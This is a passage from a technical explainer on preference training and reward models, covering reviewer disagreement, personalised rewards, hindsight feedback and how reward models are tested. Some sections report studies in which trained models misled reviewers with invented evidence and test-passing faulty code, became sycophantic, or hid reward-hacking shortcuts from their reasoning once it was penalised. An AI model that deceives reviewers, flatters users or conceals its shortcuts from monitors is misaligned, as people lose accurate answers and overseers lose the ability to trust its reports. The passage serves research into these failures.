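Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 3 between the means and a standard deviation of 1 for each draft, the predicted chance that a reader picks A is 98%. Raising both standard deviations to 6 lowers it to 64%. The model can therefore fit a nearly even vote by predicting that readers differ widely, rather than that the drafts are almost equally good.

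This version of the method still ranks the short draft above the one with the costs, though. A 60% win rate requires the short draft to have the higher mean, whatever the two standard deviations are. The method also treats the two drafts' scores as independent, so it can't represent that the readers who value the costs are the same ones who dislike the short draft. The spread is useful mainly as a warning that something outside the model is affecting the choices.

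To test the warning, the researchers used a dataset in which reviewers judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The texts themselves explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two without recording which was which.

Using the spread also made the reward model less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted distribution cut this to 13.4% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. However, the disagreement here came from giving reviewers different instructions, and scoring this cautiously could discard a draft that a minority badly needs.

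A related method, MixDPO, learns the distribution of reviewers' sensitivity to differences between texts. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the method as averaging the predicted choice probabilities over that distribution.

### Mixtures of reviewer types

A spread doesn't say which readers want which draft. Chidambaram and colleagues' method, EM-DPO, sorts reviewers into a fixed number of types and trains a generator for each:

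1. It starts with several copies of the generator and a guess about how common each type is.
2. For each reviewer, it computes the probability that she belongs to each type, given how well that type's generator predicts her choices.
3. It trains every generator with DPO on all the data, weighting each reviewer's choices by the probability that she belongs to that type.
4. It updates the estimated share of each type and repeats from step 2.

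Suppose there are two equally common types of reviewer, each with its own generator. The first type's generator gives each of a reviewer's choices a probability of 0.7, and the second's gives 0.4. After one choice, she has a 64% chance of belonging to the first type. After three, the chance is 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.064), or 84%. Most reviewers therefore need to label several pairs before the method can assign them to a type.

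The best-matching generator was more accurate than a single DPO model for simulated reviewers based on opinion polls in Britain and Pakistan, and less accurate for those based on polls in Indonesia and Mexico. No difference exceeded three percentage points.

A new user's type is usually unknown, so the researchers also train one generator to serve everyone. They minimise the largest regret of any group, where regret is the benefit a group loses by not having its own generator. In the poll experiment, this reduced the largest regret to 1.73, from 3.18 with ordinary DPO.

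### What it takes to recover the average

Shirali and colleagues instead aim for the highest average benefit, and show that it can be recovered if one reviewer of each type judges every pair of texts. Their method uses only the pairs on which all these reviewers agree.

In the budget example, a panel would have three readers who prefer the short draft by 1 and two who prefer the draft with the costs by 10. If they all follow the Bradley–Terry rule, the odds of a unanimous vote for the short draft rather than against it are e^(1+1+1−10−10), or e^(−17). Dividing the exponent by five gives −3.4, the average difference. But the panel would agree only about 2% of the time, and the method discards the other 98% of verdicts. The researchers proved that with more than three types, every DPO-like loss that reliably finds the best generator has to discard the disagreements.

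They tried the method on Llama 3 8B with three simulated types of reviewer, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model matched the true average preference in 93.9% of test cases, up from 89.6% with anonymous labels. For the generator trained with a DPO-like loss, the match rate rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

Even with less information, developers who know which comparisons came from the same person can estimate how much readers differ and partly correct DPO for those differences. Or they can train a reward model for each type of reader, average the scores and relabel the data. This avoids discarding disagreements but requires more training and storage. All of these methods assume that people choose equally consistently when the gap in benefit is the same.

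### Reward models that adapt to a user

With enough of one reviewer's choices, a reward model can be fitted with weights specific to her. Suppose she picks a draft that includes the costs over an equally long one without them 88% of the time, and a draft that is one sentence shorter 62% of the time. The logarithms of the odds are about 2 and 0.5, so including the costs adds 2 points to a draft's score and each extra sentence subtracts 0.5. She should then pick a draft with the costs and two extra sentences over one with neither 73% of the time. Real models have far too many weights to estimate separately for each user, so developers need a shared model that takes her past choices as input.

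Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a model that reads a set of example choices before scoring new texts. Its parameters stay fixed, so users can change the standard it applies by changing the examples. It gives each response a score and a measure of confidence. The Bradley–Terry rule converts the scores of two responses into a predicted probability m that response A beats response B, and the confidence values combine into a number t. Together, m and t define a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability. When m is 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.26 if t is 2 and 0.06 if t is 50, so the model can distinguish an uncertain prediction of 70% from a confident one.

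Training includes a penalty for moving away from complete uncertainty, and the penalty weakens as the number of examples grows. Even when every label agrees, the penalty keeps the best-fitting probability below 1, which prevents score gaps from growing without limit as they do in ordinary training.

Accuracy on RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2% with no examples, so the method's advantage is flexibility more than accuracy. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed them too, with up to 89% accuracy. The examples in these tests came from whole datasets, and Hong and colleagues didn't test whether the method can learn an individual's taste.

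### RMGAP and stated preferences

A reward model should be able to follow a preference that the user states before it tries to infer one. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each task has four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each response has a prompt that makes it the right choice, plus two paraphrases of that prompt. For instance, one prompt may ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation to use in a workshop for teenagers.

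None of the 24 reward models did well. The best accuracy on pairs was 69.97%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model at picking the right response out of four succeeded 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The model with the best pairwise score picked the right response in 45% of writing tasks and 56% of chat tasks.

Paraphrasing often changed the ranking. That model ranked all four responses in the same order for all three wordings only 58% of the time. Zhou and Li also prompted a much larger language model to rank the responses, and it was about as accurate but consistent only 16% of the time.

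These results probably reflect skill at reading instructions more than understanding of people. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, people checked a fifth of the tasks, and every prompt was supposed to make the preference clear. It is harder to serve a reader who needs the costs but never mentions it.

### Personal preferences or a shared standard

The case for personalisation is strong in the budget example. Giving each group its preferred draft yields an average benefit of 4.6, compared with 4.0 if everyone gets the costs and 0.6 if everyone gets the short draft. No group has to outvote another, and nobody has to decide whose benefit counts for more.

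But a user's choices include her mistakes. If a department head keeps picking summaries that leave out her department's overspending, a personalised reward model will learn to reward the omission, and the resulting summaries will make her less likely to notice the problem. Hong and colleagues' results with reversed examples show how readily a model can adopt a bad standard. Shirali and colleagues suggest using a single standard where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

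A shared standard needs a rule for combining judgements, and the obvious rules have problems. Averaging lets a small group with extreme preferences dominate, which Siththaranjan and colleagues consider potentially dangerous. If developers ask people how much they care, averaging also rewards those who exaggerate. A rule that protects the worst-off reader gives results that depend on where each reader's scale starts. If the short draft counts as zero for everyone, adding the costs leaves the majority at −1, so the rule picks the short draft. If the draft with the costs counts as zero, the short one leaves the minority at −10, so the rule picks the draft with the costs. Readers' choices are consistent with either scale. A rule based on regret avoids this problem because it uses only differences, but it still requires comparing one person's loss with another's.

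The result of any rule also depends on who the reviewers are. InstructGPT, for example, learned from just 40 contractors. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose paying customers are mostly well off. These customers prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, the US aid for low-income students, so training removes information that a poorer minority needs. Averaging can fail in the same way. If fewer than one in eleven budget reviewers came from the group that needs the costs, the average would favour the short draft.

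Appointing experts doesn't end the disagreement. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, the researchers who set the standard agreed only about 73% of the time, and the experts who ranked Chinese paintings also fell well short of full agreement. Experts may also want different things from the people who will read the text, as a finance specialist and a resident do.

It would be sensible to judge facts by a shared standard and let readers choose length, tone and technical level. This would settle many cases, but not the budget summary, because leaving out the costs shortens the text, which is a matter of taste, but also changes what the reader learns.

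## When reviewers misjudge what they are reading

Suppose a generator summarizes a budget report and invents a figure of $4.2 million for the cost of a new library. Another draft correctly states that the report gives no total. Reviewers have no time to check, and 88% of them choose the draft with the figure. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score the false draft about 2 points higher. If the reference model writes both drafts equally often, a generator trained at β = 0.1 will almost never state that the total is missing.

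The overoptimisation described earlier came mostly from errors in the reward model. Here the reward model correctly predicts the reviewers' mistaken judgments, so a larger reward model or more labels from the same reviewers would still train the generator on those mistakes.

Making wrong answers more convincing can raise approval as much as a large gain in accuracy. Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct, and reviewers approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. If the generator learns to make its wrong answers persuasive enough that reviewers approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 72.5%. To get the same increase from accuracy alone, the generator would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

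### Wrong answers that readers approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary preference training has this effect on real readers. One generator chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was right.

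The researchers trained the question-answering generator with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model. They had noticed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with a person's verdict at 0.59, almost as strongly as another person's verdict did (0.63) and more strongly than the program's true correctness did (0.49).

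The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge output from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program. The false approvals in the table come from questions that the generator got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in overall approval | False approvals before training | False approvals after |
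|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the first reward model, readers ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained generator's work, so they hadn't become careless.

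The trained generator's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a reader cited them as the reason for agreeing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the programmers wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The misleading errors therefore seem to result from the choice of reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

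These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Reviewers also had only three minutes, which is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens carefully. With an hour, they might have caught many of the errors, but people who label preference data are often in a hurry too.

### Agreement as a route to approval

A generator can also win approval by praising readers or agreeing with them even when they are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Wen and colleagues cite work by Mrinank Sharma and others showing that people sometimes approve of flawed answers for this reason.

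Even a slight preference among reviewers for summaries that agree with them can make the generator agree with nearly everyone. Suppose a reviewer mentions in her request that she considers the budget prudent. Two summaries are equally accurate, but one calls the budget prudent, and reviewers like her choose it 60% of the time. As with drafts A and B earlier, training at β = 0.1 then makes the generator produce that summary rather than the other 98% of the time.

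In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later named several changes that may have combined to cause the problem, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up records whether the user liked the reply when reading it, and people often like being agreed with.

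Sycophancy was still easy to find in 2026. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Their prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one test, each chatbot judged the same quarrel twice, once as told by each side. If it cleared both people, the researchers counted the two verdicts as sycophantic. They also had GPT-4o check the chatbots' replies to people the forum had blamed, looking for validation, softened criticism and acceptance of the person's framing.

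They sent the same prompts through the public websites and the developer interfaces. The websites generally produced more sycophancy, with an odds ratio of up to 7.56, enough to raise a rate of 20% to 65%. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern on the two-sided test, clearing both people in 43% of cases on its website and 82.3% through the developer interface.

These differences make it hard to say how much sycophancy comes from preference training. The two versions of a chatbot should share most of their training, but the website may add its own instructions, safety filters or memory. Measured sycophancy also depends on the test. Klem and Peters describe two earlier benchmarks that ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other.

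### Crediting feedback to what the reviewer believed

If reviewers approve of a false figure because they think it is true, their approval still shows that they want the correct figure. Developers go wrong only if they treat it as approval of the false one. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when developers can recover what reviewers want from such feedback. They mention an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators, watching on video, thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, and they rewarded it. If developers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have treated the reward as approval of grasping.

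In their theory, a text has features, and the reviewer attaches a value R to each one. Let λ be the amount of a feature that is really in the text, and ε the amount the reviewer believes is there. Then:

- True value of the text = sum of λ × R over all features
- Reviewer's rating = sum of ε × R over all features

Ordinary training treats the rating as the true value. Lang and Forré instead infer R from the reviewers' ratings and beliefs, then combine it with the real features.

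Suppose the reviewer gives 2 points for stating a cost and takes off 6 if the cost is false, but the developers don't know these values. She rates two drafts. The first contains the invented figure of $4.2 million. The second says the library will cost $4.2 trillion, which she recognises as absurd.

| Draft | Really states a cost / cost is false | Reviewer believes | Her rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
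| $4.2 million | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 2 | −4 |
| $4.2 trillion | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | −4 | −4 |

Developers who know her beliefs can infer from the first rating that stating a cost adds 2 to a draft's value, and from the second that it also subtracts 6 if the cost is false, because 2 − 6 = −4. They can then give the first draft its true value of −4, although she rated it 2.

Without the second draft, the ratings fit any value for a false cost, including a positive one, so the inferred reward might even encourage inventions. Lang and Forré use "ambiguity" to mean the range of possibilities that the feedback leaves open. In their example, a reviewer misses a security flaw in a program, and the inferred values could reward flaws. Adding a program in which she notices a flaw solves the problem.

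The ambiguity disappears if reviewers' beliefs are varied enough that the real features of every possible text can be written as a weighted sum of the features reviewers believed they saw in the texts they rated. This general condition is called completeness. Prior knowledge can make up for some missing ratings. In an example about a child's taste in stories, four ratings reveal how she values four features, but three ratings are enough if developers already know that she values scariness and moral lessons by equal and opposite amounts.

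All this assumes that developers know which features matter to the reviewer and what she believed about each text. In practice they see only her rating. She may have given the first draft 2 points because she thought the figure was true, or because she knew it was invented and didn't mind. The generator should learn opposite lessons in these two cases, but developers can't tell them apart from the rating alone.

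Lang and Forré relax the assumption by allowing a broader model of beliefs in place of the true one, which must be able to reproduce every combination of ratings and true values that the true model could produce. The broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so it may need more varied feedback. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large language models, but their paper is theoretical.

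Developers could ask reviewers directly whether they think, for example, that the figure appears in the report. This would help only with features the developers thought to ask about. Something must also detect that the $4.2 million is false before the generator can lose points for it. A program that compares the summary with the report might do that, but many claims have no such check.

### Beliefs about what the generator can do

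Reviewers' preferences can also depend on their beliefs about the system they are training. Suppose a reviewer compares two openings for a summary, one that introduces a breakdown by department and one that introduces only the total. She might prefer the first if she expects the generator to get the breakdown right, and the second if she expects mistakes.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, build this into the formula for choices. They keep the Bradley–Terry form but replace the score with the total advantage of the actions shown, meaning how much better each is than the system's usual behaviour. The formula computes that advantage as if the system will go on to behave the way the reviewer imagines:

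P(first chosen) = σ(α × (believed advantage of first − believed advantage of second))

The number α describes how consistently she chooses.

The paper's main example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safe one. Say the cliff road is worth 1 if the car gets through and −1 if it falls, and the safe road is worth 0. A reviewer who thinks the car will fall 10% of the time values the cliff road at 0.8 and prefers it. If the trained car actually falls 60% of the time, the cliff road is worth −0.2 on average, and training on her preference has made the car worse.

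Dandekar and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. Let δ be the gap between the value that the reviewer's belief gives an action and the value under the ideal belief, which is the one that leads to the best trained system. Let γ be the discount factor, by which a reward counts for less with each step of delay. A single such gap then lowers the trained system's expected return by at most:

δ / (1 − γ)

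Dividing by 1 − γ covers the worst case, in which the system meets the same situation at every step and loses δ each time. The total loss is then δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ / (1 − γ). In the cliff example δ is 1, so with γ at 0.9 the upper limit is 10, although the actual loss is 0.2.

The proof covers a system that stores a separate decision for each situation, learns from comparisons of single steps and follows every preference exactly. It also assumes that reviewers never choose at random. A language model shares its parameters across all situations, so a reviewer's mistaken belief about one situation can change the model's behaviour in others. Dandekar and colleagues do not resolve that case.

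One experiment tested the idea in a small simulated grid with cliffs, where the trained agent moved at random some of the time. When half its moves were random, the agent scored −7.36 if the simulated reviewer knew this and −8.45 if the reviewer assumed perfect control. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates of random movement. The exception was 10% random moves, where the agent scored 3.11 when the reviewer assumed perfect control and 1.47 when the reviewer knew the true rate.

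To test whether such beliefs affect real people's choices, the researchers had participants compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, one video showed faster driving with less room for error, and the other showed slower, safer driving. Before comparing them, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight of these to make three equal groups of 46.

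The analysis used only the answers for which these 138 people reported extremely high confidence. Those who had seen the crash chose the safer driving more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If there were no ties, a random person from the crash group would have made safer choices than a random person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

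This is decent evidence that beliefs about a system can change preferences, but the task was judging driving, not text. A driving clip ends before the consequences are known, so the viewer has to imagine them, while a reviewer with a finished summary has less to imagine. Her opinion of the generator may matter more through its effect on how carefully she checks the generator's figures, which the study didn't test.

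Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing reviewers representative examples of the system's current behaviour before they start. A developer could steer the labels by showing only the best examples, which the researchers count as manipulation.

### Asking again after the consequences

A reviewer who can't check a figure today may learn next month that it was wrong. Ordinary preference training asks for her opinion straight away, so the answer depends on her foresight, and the generator's own text can distort that foresight. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting feedback in hindsight. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so their method simulates them:

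1. A simulated customer asks a chatbot for advice and decides what to buy.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, for example that the new television lacks the 8K resolution the customer needed.
3. An evaluator who has seen both the conversation and the outcome chooses between two such interactions.
4. Training with PPO or DPO uses these choices in the normal way.

During training, another language model played the customer and the evaluator. To test the results, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people and gave each a shopping task with one fixed requirement. Half consulted a Llama 3 chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after those who bought had learned whether the product met the requirement.

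The researchers also scored the outcome of each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
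| Quality of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers could return the product) | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots about equally. A reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would have scored the honest chatbot about the same as the other. This agrees with what Wen and colleagues found, in a setting where people could not check what they were told.

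The benefit carried over to some other tests, but only slightly for sycophancy. One benchmark measures how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change, so lower scores are better. Llama 3 scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training on hindsight.

The method depends less on the simulator than one might expect. In simulated tests, a chatbot based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached an average decision quality of 0.18 with a 70-billion-parameter simulator and 0.12 with its own model as the simulator. Training on immediate feedback led to −0.71. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator doesn't see the conversation when it produces the outcome. Its predictions may be wrong, but the chatbot can't make them more favorable by flattering the customer.

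Shopping is an easy case for a simulator, however. Each product had a list of features, so the simulator could look up whether a television had 8K resolution. To simulate the consequences of an invented library cost, it would need the real cost, or at least the information that the report didn't give one. If it used the invented $4.2 million, the simulated council would approve the library, nothing would go wrong, and the reviewer would be even happier with the false summary. The simulated evaluator's choices matched the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios the researchers checked, but that test concerned the evaluator's preferences, not whether the simulated outcomes were realistic.

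Hindsight also doesn't help when the customer never discovers the error. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 one did too. The customer learned that the $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks and had no reason to complain. Someone reading a budget summary that leaves out an overspend could likewise have no reason to complain if they never hear about it.

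The simulation can also leave out harm that occurs after it stops. If rewards at each step vary by at most 1, stopping N steps after the conversation can leave out a difference of up to γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ) in discounted reward between two pieces of advice. With γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20 and about 0.05 for N = 50.

### Penalising what the generator writes about its shortcuts

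Many generators write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer can find things there that the answer hides. For example, a generator might write that it can't find a cost and will make up a plausible figure. If training penalises such statements, the generator can avoid the penalty by leaving them out and still inventing the figure.

Google saw something like this happen by accident. In one training run, a penalty meant for shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026)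 quotes the main figures.

If those signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts there were, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention grew from 11 to 46. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The run was small and not part of any production model. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google treats this as evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

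## Testing whether the reward model predicts its reviewers

Even a reward model that predicts its reviewers perfectly reproduces their mistakes, and errors in its predictions add more. "This model predicts its reviewers" can mean any of five claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' labels are repeatable | The same people judge the same pairs again without seeing their first answers |
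| The model predicts unseen labels | Choices by people whose labels played no part in its training |
| Its probabilities are calibrated | Where it predicts a 70% chance for a draft, reviewers choose that draft about 70% of the time |
| It holds up on new prompts and on the trained generator's text | Fresh labels on both |
| Its score forecasts training results | Many generators, each trained with a different reward model, and an independent measure of their text |

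*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on a fixed set of pairs. Measuring this tests the second claim but not the last one.

### Whether reviewers repeat their choices

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The language model had stored facts about the person when it wrote one answer but not the other. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. In some of the other comparisons, participants may have switched to "about the same", which was also an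 option.

The researchers fitted and tested their reward model only on pairs in which reviewers rated one text "much better" than the other. These labels are cleaner, but the resulting accuracy doesn't measure how well the model predicts reviewers' choices when the two texts are closer in quality.

Repeatable labels can still measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one reviewer may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both will repeat their choices, but a reward model trained on their pooled labels will learn a mixture of two standards. To detect this, developers have to study how reviewers understand the question. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend rewording the question and changing the order of the options, since a real preference should stay the same after either change.

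Averages over many people are steadier than single labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each half. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 is perfect. This test can't detect a habit that all the reviewers share, because the habit would show up in both halves.

Language models used as judges repeat their own scores far more consistently than people do, but that doesn't show that they agree with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average score from nine people, whose own scores correlated with one another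 at 0.97 on average. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average, on a scale of 0 to 100. The answers came from a very weak generator, so the exact correlations may not hold for better judges and better text.

### The agreement ceiling

Because reviewers disagree, no predictor can match every label. Suppose that in every pair a share q of reviewers prefers the more popular draft. Two reviewers agree if both choose the popular draft or both choose the other one:

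Agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If two reviewers agree 70% of the time, then:

q = (1 + √(2 × 0.7 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + √0.4) / 2 ≈ 0.816

A predictor can do no better than always choosing the draft most reviewers prefer, which matches a single reviewer's label about 82% of the time. A reward model with 75% accuracy is therefore about four-fifths of the way from guessing (50%) to the highest possible accuracy, whereas it would be halfway if 100% were possible.

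The ceiling depends a good deal on the assumption of equal shares. If reviewers were instead unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two reviewers would still agree 70% of the time, but the best predictor would match only 70% of labels, because it could do no better than chance on the split pairs. Equal shares and this case are the two extremes, so an agreement rate of 70% implies a ceiling between 70% and 82%.

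Studies with almost the same rate of agreement between human judges have reported very different ceilings on a model's accuracy. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats that rate as a practical upper bound and concludes that its method, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning, found that people agreed 71.7% of the time. It assumed equally noisy labels with three options and calculated a ceiling of about 84%.

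The first figure is the lowest value the ceiling could have. If experts split in the same proportion on every pair, the ceiling would be 83% for a single expert's label, so the method may have much more room to improve than the researchers suggest. Three labels per pair can't show whether the disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated in some of the pairs, because with only two options the share of unanimous pairs follows from the agreement rate and adds no information. Four or more labels per pair would start to show the difference.

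The ceiling also depends on what counts as the right answer. If the test uses the majority vote of three reviewers instead of one reviewer's label, the ceiling in the equal-share example rises from 82% to 91%, because a majority vote is less noisy.

Accuracy well above the ceiling may mean that test labels leaked into the training data. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences about graphic design, puts its ceiling at 74.1% and treats anything above 78% as suspect. Its ceiling is the average share of a five-person panel that sided with the panel's majority. This measure overstates agreement in a panel that small, because five people voting at random would put 69% of their votes on the winning side on average.

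These ceilings apply to a predictor that doesn't use the reviewer's identity. Where reviewers have lasting differences, a predictor that uses it can do better, and its ceiling depends on how often the reviewer repeats her own choices. For the "much better" pairs in the memory study, the repeat rate of 73.9% would put that ceiling at about 85%, ignoring ties.

The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted which of two answers people chose 72.8% of the time, tested on participants whose labels it had never seen. It uses a language model to compare the answers on about a dozen criteria and fits a weight to each criterion from people's choices. A language model asked directly for a verdict was right 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. Both figures are close to the score from always guessing the more common choice, and any accuracy figure should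 be reported with that baseline.

### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose a reward model predicts 300 of 400 choices correctly. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of its accuracy is:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) ≈ 0.022

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 points, either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 71% to 79%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many pairs.

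Pairs labelled by the same reviewer are often not independent. If 40 reviewers label ten pairs each, a correlation of only 0.1 between the model's results on the same reviewer's pairs multiplies the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The interval then grows to nearly ±6 points.

Results for individual subjects are based on even fewer pairs. *DualEval* (2026) reports how often two reward models picked the winner of human comparisons, excluding ties.

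| Prompts | Pairs | Public reward model | Proprietary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% |

The proprietary model is clearly better on the first three sets. On the miscellaneous prompts the difference is six points, which is smaller than each figure's margin of error. A developer can learn little from one average, because the public model is useful on mathematics but only a little better than guessing on code.

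### Calibration

Accuracy only measures how often reviewers choose the draft the model rates higher. To test the model's probabilities, developers group the pairs by predicted probability and count how often reviewers chose the higher-rated draft in each group. If the model gives that draft a 90% chance in each of 200 pairs and reviewers choose it in only 150 (75%), the model is overconfident.

Halving every score gap would correct this, because the odds would fall from 9 to 1 to their square root, 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. The ranking of the drafts and the accuracy wouldn't change, so two reward models can be equally accurate while one is far more confident than the other. Training on the overconfident one has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient, so the generator moves further from the reference model than the reviewers' choices justify.

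A calibrated model can also be useless. If reviewers choose the first draft shown half the time, a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell any two drafts apart. Developers therefore need both measures. Calibration takes more data to measure, because each group needs enough pairs of its own. With 100 pairs in the 70% group, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. One constant also can't correct every error. A model may be overconfident about long drafts and underconfident about short ones, and these errors can cancel out within each group, making the model look calibrated overall.

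### Accuracy on the generator's own text

During training, the reward model scores only what the generator writes. Razin and colleagues measured how much a reward model's accuracy depends on which model wrote the test text. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs, some written by the generator they were about to train and some by other models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" preferences in place of people.

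| Share of training prompts with the generator's own text | Accuracy on the generator's text | Accuracy on other models' text |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A developer who tested only on other models' text would choose the last reward model, which is the worst of the five on the generator's text. Training the generator on reward models of this kind worked poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. The 75% mixture did almost as well as the first model on the generator's text and much better on everything else.

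These figures describe the generator before training, so developers have to repeat the test on later versions. In Nemotron-Cascade, responses kept getting longer as the 7B reward model's scores rose. A reward model like that could seem reliable when tested on the shorter responses from the start of training.

### RewardBench 2 and what it forecasts

The best-known recent benchmark is the one that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RewardBench 2*. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real chatbot users. The researchers checked that none overlapped with twenty common tests of language models, because shared prompts could make the benchmark look more predictive than it is. In five of its six domains, the reward model scores four responses and has to give the highest score to the only right one, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time:

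- **Factuality:** two language models must agree on whether each response is accurate.
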